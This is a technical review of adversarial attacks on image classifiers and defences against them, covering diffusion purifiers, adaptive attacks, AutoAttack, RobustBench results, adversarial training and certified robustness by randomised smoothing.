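The noise is meant to mask the perturbation. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem from the paper that introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this type. Under this theorem, attacked and clean pictures become statistically alike as more noise is added, so a well-trained model should restore both to ordinary pictures.

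Adding a little noise is not enough to remove a perturbation, as the linear cat-and-dog classifier shows. A perturbation of 8/255 moved its score by 0.96, while random noise eight times as strong typically moves it by only 0.14. The perturbation remains under the noise, so the purifier has to remove it by redrawing the picture. Much stronger noise, though, hides what the picture showed, and the purifier may then turn a cat into a convincing dog even with no attacker involved. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a realistic picture but not one of the right class.

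Researchers have measured these purifiers in several ways, with widely different results. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues list for a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks. In the last column, PGD calculates its gradient through the purifier, or a shortened version of it, and averages over the random noise.

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD through the purifier |
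|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and others, 2021 | 85.7% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure, 2022 | 90.1% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 90.2% | 82.3% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| NADD, 2026 | 90.2% | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |

Measured accuracy for these purifiers is 26 to 35 points higher under BPDA, the attack that revealed the weakness of the 2018 purifiers, than under PGD. AutoAttack is also weaker than PGD against all four purifiers, probably because most of it was designed for classifiers that give the same answer every time. Against three adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison, AutoAttack is the stronger attack, with accuracies of 61 to 63 percent compared with 65 to 66 percent under PGD.

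### Why BPDA does poorly on diffusion purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues offered an explanation in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026). The simplest form of BPDA assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same picture. They mapped how eight purifiers change ordinary pictures and found that this assumption holds fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression. Diffusion purifiers change the structure of even a clean picture, so the gradient BPDA calculates does not match the actual purifier's. The same mismatch may have contributed to BPDA's limited success against Defense-GAN, which also redraws the picture.

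Their own attack uses a better stand-in, a small diffusion purifier that removes the noise in only three steps. It calculates gradients through this stand-in and averages over five random runs. It never uses the purifier under attack, though the attacker does know the classifier behind that purifier. The shares of wrong labels below are for ImageNet-type photographs with changes of at most 4/255.

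| Purifier | Ordinary PGD | BPDA | Attack through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |

DiffPure made the classifier mislabel 4.8 percent of these photographs before any attack. Ordinary PGD, computed as if there were no purifier, raised this to 6.0 percent. An attack that took the purifier into account fooled the classifier on most photographs with the same budget, so testing with ordinary PGD alone would make DiffPure seem much more effective than it is.

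The stand-in also worked on purifiers of quite different designs. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping a purifier secret, or switching between several at random, offers less protection than it seems, because a perturbation that survives one tends to survive the others.

### More noise, held near the original

The newest purifier in the first table, NADD, uses far more noise than DiffPure. At NADD's preferred noise level, an older diffusion model could no longer restore a photograph of a panda to a recognisable image. NADD therefore pulls the picture back towards the input as it removes the noise. It aims for a random point in a ring around the input, so that the result preserves what the picture shows without returning close enough to restore the perturbation. It also adds fresh noise at each step.

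When Nguyen and colleagues let the pull continue to the last step, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero, because the purifier restored the perturbation along with the image content. They therefore switch the pull off earlier, while the ordinary process can still remove the remaining noise. On ImageNet, NADD takes about a second per picture, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier.

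Under AutoAttack, NADD reached 44.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a record among both purifiers and adversarially trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, however, its accuracy was almost 12 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. The researchers ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with gradients through the whole purifier, which is more than many earlier papers did. But they measured each robust accuracy on 512 images and left attacks that exploit the ring or the noise schedule to future research, so the figures are best read as upper limits.

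### Does a realistic picture resist attack?

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested purifiers that compress a picture and restore it. Some compressors are designed only to keep pixel values close to the original, which slightly blurs the result. Others are also designed to make the result look realistic, so they add plausible detail such as the texture of leaves. If a compressor replaces the fine detail that carries a perturbation with invented detail, little of the perturbation may remain.

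The researchers designed several adaptive attacks, but ran only PGD against one compressor, MRIC. In one adaptive attack, they trained a separate network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients, a form of BPDA that does not assume the purifier leaves the image unchanged. The table shows a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy under the most effective attack tried on each compressor.

| Compressor | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
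|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

Realism helped in every comparison, and Räber and colleagues argue that broken gradients do not explain the benefit. However, their attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, and longer attacks could narrow the gap. The results are already weak for a defence, since even with the best compressor the attacker can cause an error on about four pictures in five at 8/255.

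### Recovering the label by attacking again

A defender might not need a clean picture if they can work out what the label was before the attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, January 2026) presents a method for doing this. Its example is a car that detects that somebody has tampered with a sign. Rejecting the picture is not enough, because the car still has to know whether to stop.

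The method attacks the altered picture a second time. It lowers the score of the current label until the label changes, then assumes the new label is the original one. Many attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they leave the picture just across the boundary from its correct label. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat stopped as soon as "dog" had the highest score, with logits of 4.1 for dog, 4.0 for cat and 1.5 for fox. Slightly lowering the dog logit makes "cat" the highest again.

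Morimoto and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 successfully attacked pictures for each combination of attack and dataset. Attacking these pictures a second time recovered the correct label for 91 to 100 percent of them, even when the first attack had not used gradients.

Targeted examples are harder to repair. A targeted attack may have to move a cat image a long way before the classifier labels it "dog", particularly if "dog" originally had a very low score. The smallest change that removes the "dog" label may then produce a third label instead of restoring "cat". For example, if the logits are 9.0 for dog, 4.2 for fox and 4.0 for cat, and the repair lowers only the "dog" logit, the label changes to "fox". Morimoto and colleagues report that the method also performs consistently on targeted attacks, but name low-ranked target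 labels as a remaining difficulty.

An attacker who knows about the method can deliberately make repair harder, for example by running the Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ. The seven attacks used a software library's default settings, so nobody had adjusted them to do this.

The method also needs a detector to select which pictures to apply it to, because it would change the label of an unaltered dog photograph too. Detectors can also be evaded. One from 2018 flagged pictures whose distances to other pictures inside the network looked unusual, and its designers had tried and failed to evade it. Athalye and colleagues tested it on high-confidence adversarial pictures made without knowledge of the detector, and it classified 97 percent of them as harmless.

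### Signs that a test was too weak

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the stated threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack has to be redesigned too. Attempting an adaptive attack is not enough, since the detector's designers attempted one but did it badly.

Some results show that an attack is weak without anyone having to design a better one. An attack with many steps should never do worse than one with a single step, and an attacker with full access to the model should never do worse than one without it. Random guessing within the budget should not find adversarial images that a gradient attack misses. A much larger budget should produce clearly more errors, and with an unlimited budget the attack should always succeed.

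Jalal and colleagues used their own attack to train a classifier, combining ordinary adversarial training with pairs of similar generated digits that the classifier labelled differently. This raised accuracy under PGD at an L2 budget of 1.5 from 89.9 to 96.3 percent. At a budget of 2.5, accuracy was 76.1 percent without the pairs and 95.2 percent with them. Either the method protects far beyond the budget it was trained for, or PGD is getting stuck and missing adversarial examples. The paper's comparison uses PGD with 40 or 100 steps, which cannot show which explanation is right.

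Räber and colleagues make a similar criticism of work on diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim defeated DiffPure with a better attack and then proposed an improved purifier, but tested it only against that attack. Passing this test shows only that the old attack no longer works, and an attacker who studied the new purifier might still defeat it. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences in this way in 2020 and defeated all of them.

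### Can AI agents do the testing?

Few defences get a thorough second test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found about 1,650 papers that seemed to propose or discuss defences, but counted just over thirty published defences that later analysis had proved ineffective. Researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so papers on attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. Old code is another obstacle. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, only 46 had defences that the team could get to run.

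They turned these into a benchmark for AI agents, meaning language models that can write and run programs. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce pictures that defeat it. Scoring is automatic because it only requires measuring the classifier's accuracy on those pictures. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse.

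An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the course versions of the defences but only 13 percent of the real ones. The agent that did best on real code broke 21 percent of the real defences and 54 percent of the course versions. Success on the tidier course versions was therefore a poor guide to success on research code, even for ranking the two agents.

Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this raised the scores much, since giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. They also warn that defeating one implementation does not conclusively break the defence, because the code may be simplified or badly tuned.

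The scores are for models available by early 2025 and probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. If agents become reliable at this task, developers could have them run adaptive attacks on every new purifier before publishing it, though this would test the purifier only against the attacks the agents tried.

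## Adversarial training and proofs of robustness

Unlike purification, adversarial training changes the classifier itself, by attacking it throughout training and teaching it the correct label for each attacked picture. This method has held up much better against renewed attacks than the purifiers of 2018, but only a mathematical proof can rule out untried attacks.

### Training on attacked pictures

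Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the classifier's weights and y for the correct label, training solves

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of J(x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's task, finding the change δ that most increases the loss for the correct label. The outer part is the developer's, finding weights that keep the loss low even after that change. For a photograph of a cat, training works as follows:

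1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the current classifier to raise the loss for "cat", usually for 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Keep the label "cat" and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked picture.
4. Discard the attacked picture. The weights have changed, so the next attack on this photograph has to start again.

Every PGD step requires another gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a 10-step attack makes each training step nine times as expensive.

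A common variant called TRADES separates accuracy from stability. Its loss is

J(x, y) + β · max over δ of K( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where K measures how much the classifier's probabilities differ between the original and the attacked picture. The first term teaches the classifier that the original shows a cat. The second penalises any change in its answer under attack, and a higher β gives this more weight.

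### Generated pictures as training data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those without resisting attacks on new ones. A generative model can supply more training images. Liu and Hsieh used a GAN for this in 2018, with a modest gain.

Diffusion models have since taken over this role, and their quality seems to matter more than the number of pictures. RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, lists two networks with the same design, WideResNet-70-16. The 2021 network was trained with 100 million generated pictures and kept 66.1 percent accuracy under attack. The 2023 network was trained with half as many, from better diffusion models, and kept 70.7 percent. The training methods may also have differed in other ways.

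Bartoldson and colleagues tested the effect of picture quality by generating CIFAR-10 pictures with seven settings, from crude to very realistic. Better pictures lowered the loss under attack at every level of computation. The setting with the best quality score combined a diffusion model with a discriminator, a component of GANs, which steers the model towards realistic pictures.

They trained their largest network on 300 million generated pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict from the trend across their smaller networks that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest network used.

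### Resisting random changes

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed probabilistic adversarial training, which pursues a different goal. It tries to raise the probability that a random change, drawn from a bell curve around the photograph, leaves the label correct. They prove a lower limit on this probability, which simplifies to

probability ≥ 1 − (average loss under random changes) / (lowest loss of any mislabelled picture)

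When a classifier mislabels a picture, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least 0.69. If the average loss under random changes to a picture is 0.07, at least about 90 percent of those changes leave the label correct.

The method samples changes that tend to cause errors, then gives each sample a weight proportional to e^(−c × loss). With c = 1, two samples with losses of 0.5 and 3.0 get weights of 0.92 and 0.08. Their weighted average loss is 0.69, compared with a plain average of 1.75, so the worst changes influence training much less than in the ordinary method. With unlimited samples, the weights would exactly cancel the preference for harmful changes, leaving only the average over random changes.

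Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains on their own measure, but that measure is a weak guide to security because attackers do not choose changes at random.

### How AutoAttack works

Developers used to test their own defences with attacks they had set up themselves, and often set them up badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to replace these tests with a fixed set of four attacks:

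- **APGD on the usual loss.** This version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when too few steps raise the loss, and resumes from the best picture found so far.
- **APGD with targets.** The same search runs once for each of nine wrong labels.
- **FAB with targets.** This attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a given label, again for nine labels.
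- **Square Attack.** It tries random square patches for up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradient, so it can succeed where a defence has broken the gradients.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and all four attacks fail.

The targeted APGD runs use a new loss. Write z for the logits, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest of them. For correct label y and target t, the attack maximises

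−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 2 for fox and 1 for horse. With "dog" as the target, the value is −2/3.5, or −0.57. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, much as defensive distillation did, the value is still −0.57, so the attack keeps a usable gradient.

The value turns positive once dog's logit exceeds cat's. The classifier is then wrong, but fox's logit may be higher than both. AutoAttack uses targets only to search in more directions and counts any error as a success. Nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet.

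Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 classifiers.

Weaker attacks still make new defences look more robust than they are. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy from 49.1 to 58.7 percent under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3 to 47.3 percent under the stronger AutoAttack.

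### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It runs AutoAttack on each one, and its organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks, partly to stop developers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack. These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026, for changes of up to 8/255:

| Classifier | No attack | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
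|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.7% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues hold first place, although MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes their trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal signals. An attack that used BPDA to get past this step cut the modified network's accuracy to 73.1 percent, slightly below that of the original. The 1.6-point gain therefore seems to have come from making AutoAttack less effective. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the same kind of attack cut another MeanSparse network's accuracy from 44.8 to 42.3 percent.

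Each of these percentages is an upper limit on the classifier's true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. Even two attacks of similar strength succeed on different pictures. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with an older one, both of which change only a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack fooled classifiers on 455 pictures that the older one missed, and the older one fooled them on 263 that the new one missed, so running either attack alone would have overstated robustness.

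### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A classifier that resists attacks usually makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 classifiers from RobustBench by comparing each with the best ordinary classifier available and with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures and budget | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, AutoAttack | Highest accuracy, AutoAttack | Average gap to best ordinary classifier | Average gap to similar design |
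|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 75.3% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 87.3% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 44.8% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 62.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

Comparing similar designs better shows how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs. The comparison is only approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the classifiers. VanillaBench also relies on AutoAttack alone, so its highest figure for CIFAR-10 is MeanSparse's 75.3 percent.

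The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out at least one stronger ImageNet classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0 percent under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion pictures. The average ImageNet classifier in VanillaBench does better than the purifier NADD, which scored 44.2 percent at 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues presented that score as a record, but it can be one only among the networks they compared.

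Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues' break-even formula assumes that a robust classifier loses nothing to attacks, but the CIFAR-10 averages allow a more realistic version. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and suppose every attack succeeds against the ordinary classifier. The two classifiers are then equally accurate when

(1 − p) × 95.1 = (1 − p) × 87.5 + p × 53.4

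which gives a p of about 12 percent. For the network at the top of the leaderboard, compared with the ordinary one in the same list, p is only about 1.5 percent. Compared with the best ordinary classifier, at 99.5 percent accuracy, it is about 7 percent. As with the original formula, a lower p would be enough if errors caused by attackers did more harm.

### Any wrong label or "dog"

RobustBench's main ranking counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An attacker who needs a specific wrong label, such as "dog", has a harder task, so robust accuracy usually understates how well a classifier resists being forced to give that label.

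The leading CIFAR-10 network mislabels 26.3 percent of test pictures under attack. An attacker who picked a wrong label at random would succeed on 2.9 percent of all test pictures if only one wrong label were reachable for each mislabeled picture, and on 26.3 percent if all nine were. The true rate within this range can't be worked out from robust accuracy alone, and a stronger attack could raise both limits.

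Direct measurements of targeted attacks on robust networks are scarce. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that 10 steps of targeted PGD did less damage to its defence than 10 steps of untargeted PGD. Jung and Szyller's attack success rates, including the 36.8 percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, almost certainly count any wrong label, although the paper describes them as targeted. Their network without planted errors had 84.22 percent accuracy before the attack and 49.43 percent after it, so it lost 41.31 percent of the pictures it had labelled correctly, which is exactly the success rate they list. The same calculation reproduces their rates for two other training methods.

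Cats are an exception to the general rule that a chosen label is much harder to reach. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy separately for each class. Under PGD attack, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method correctly labelled 52.1 percent of all CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 25.3 percent of cats, compared with 38.6 percent of dogs and 71.6 percent of cars. Cats were also the most vulnerable class under three other training methods.

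The errors were also concentrated on certain wrong labels. Attacked pictures of cats were often labelled as dogs, and vice versa, while on a similar dataset almost no dogs were labelled as trucks. If the attacker could get two-thirds of the mislabelled cats labelled as dogs, the cat-to-dog attack would succeed about 50 percent of the time, slightly more often than an attack that accepts any wrong label succeeds on the average picture.

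Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found cats much more vulnerable than other CIFAR-10 classes. Ordinary networks show such differences too, but adversarial training tends to widen them. A developer who cares about a particular confusion, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, would need to test that pair directly.

### Planting errors to find weak spots

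Jung and Szyller's deliberately mislabelled training pictures, called canaries, also showed differences between training methods that scored nearly the same on the usual test. Robust accuracy was 51.3 percent for Mądry and colleagues' method, 52.7 percent for MART and 49.8 percent for TRADES. With a budget of 8/255, the attack restored the correct label for 91.1 percent of the canaries that the network had learned under Mądry and colleagues' method, 88.6 percent under MART and 64.3 percent under TRADES. Half that budget, 4/255, was enough for 61 percent of the canaries under Mądry and colleagues' method.

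The networks learned different sets of canaries, which complicates the comparison. TRADES learned 98 percent of the wrong labels and the first method only 67 percent. A mislabelled cat is also likely to be surrounded by similar pictures labelled "cat", which may make its wrong label unusually easy to undo. The audit is good evidence that robustness varies greatly from picture to picture, but weaker evidence that correctly labelled pictures are as fragile as the canaries.

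### Proof by majority vote

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within a certain distance. It turns any classifier into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Classify all the copies.
3. Output the label that most copies received.

Let p_A be the share of noisy copies labelled "cat" and p_B the share with the next most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 size below

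R = σ/2 × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the majority label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for a share of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. A change of size r can lower the position of cat's share on the bell curve by at most r/σ and raise that of any other label by at most the same amount. This holds for every classifier, however irregular its boundaries.

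Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90 percent of the copies are labelled "cat", with all other labels together getting 10 percent. The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of size 0.5 can lower cat's position from 1.28 to 0.28 at worst, which still leaves it 61 percent of the copies. A change of about 0.64 can lower its share to half, so the proof does not cover larger changes.

The radius is larger for an attacker who needs "dog". If only 1 percent of the copies are labelled "dog", its position is −2.33 and the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 2.33), or about 0.90. At that distance, cat's share could fall to 30 percent and dog's could rise to match it. Between 0.64 and 0.90, the attacker might get the label "fox" but cannot get "dog". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls this weaker guarantee targeted robustness.

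Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so researchers estimate the true share of each label from a sample. If the classifier labels all 10,000 copies in a sample "cat", the true share of "cat" is at least 99.93 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. With a σ of 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.6. A larger radius would require more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the copies harder to classify.

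An L2 radius of 0.64 covers any CIFAR-10 change of up to 2.9 steps out of 255 per value, because the picture has 3,072 values. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, the same radius only covers changes of up to 0.4 steps per value, far below the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. It also covers larger changes if they are confined to a few pixels.

### Certified accuracy

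Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proven radius is at least a given size. A recent method raises it by having a diffusion model remove the noise from each copy before classification. The proof remains valid because it treats the diffusion model and the classifier as one classifier. The reported robustness of diffusion purifiers, by contrast, depends on the attacks used to test them.

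With this approach, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 79 percent accuracy on ImageNet when no radius is required. Certified accuracy was 74 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, 64 percent at 1.0, 56 percent at 1.5 and zero at 2.0. An attack of size 2.0 may still fail, since a method that tests a limited number of copies cannot prove a radius above a certain ceiling.

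*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher figures for a different norm, L1, with 84.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1 percent at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8 and 29.2 percent at the same radii. Within a radius of 3.0, an attacker can change three values from minimum to maximum, or 765 values by one step each.

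These results rest on an extra approximation. The method treats the network as linear near the picture and calculates how noise affects its output, instead of relying only on votes from many noisy copies. This makes certification almost ten times faster. But if the network is far from linear within the range of the noise, the calculated vote shares can be wrong, which isn't a risk with plain majority voting.

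Jung and Szyller also planted canaries in a smoothed classifier. The average proven radius was 0.449 for ordinary pictures and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a proven radius, as the theory predicts. A proven radius shows only that the label can't change within it, so a picture with the wrong label can have one too.

### When the proof and the attack nearly meet

Interval bound propagation can prove robustness without random noise. It replaces each pixel value with the range the budget allows, then passes these ranges through the network to compute lower and upper bounds on each layer's outputs. If the lower bound on the cat logit is higher than the upper bound on every other logit, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

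In the linear cat-and-dog example, the dog score stays at least 0.02 below the cat score for every change of up to 4/255, so no such change can make the classifier output "dog". In a deep network, the method allows combinations of extreme values that no single picture could produce, so the ranges widen at every layer and a proof may fail even where no attack exists.

Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this greatly reduces accuracy. A small network of this kind on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels only 44.7 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. At a budget of 8/255, the proof guarantees correct labels for 32.24 percent of the test pictures, and the network labels 32.64 percent correctly under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so no future attack within that budget can lower the AutoAttack figure by more than 0.4 points.

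The guarantee holds only in exact arithmetic, and Jung and Szyller cite earlier work in which attackers exploited rounding errors to violate certificates. It also covers only pictures close to the ones tested, which is why Dunn and colleagues could fool a certified digit classifier with newly generated digits.

The leading network on RobustBench is 73.7 percent accurate under AutoAttack, more than twice as accurate as the small certified network. But the leaderboard lists no proven minimum for its accuracy, so a better attack could still lower it by any amount.
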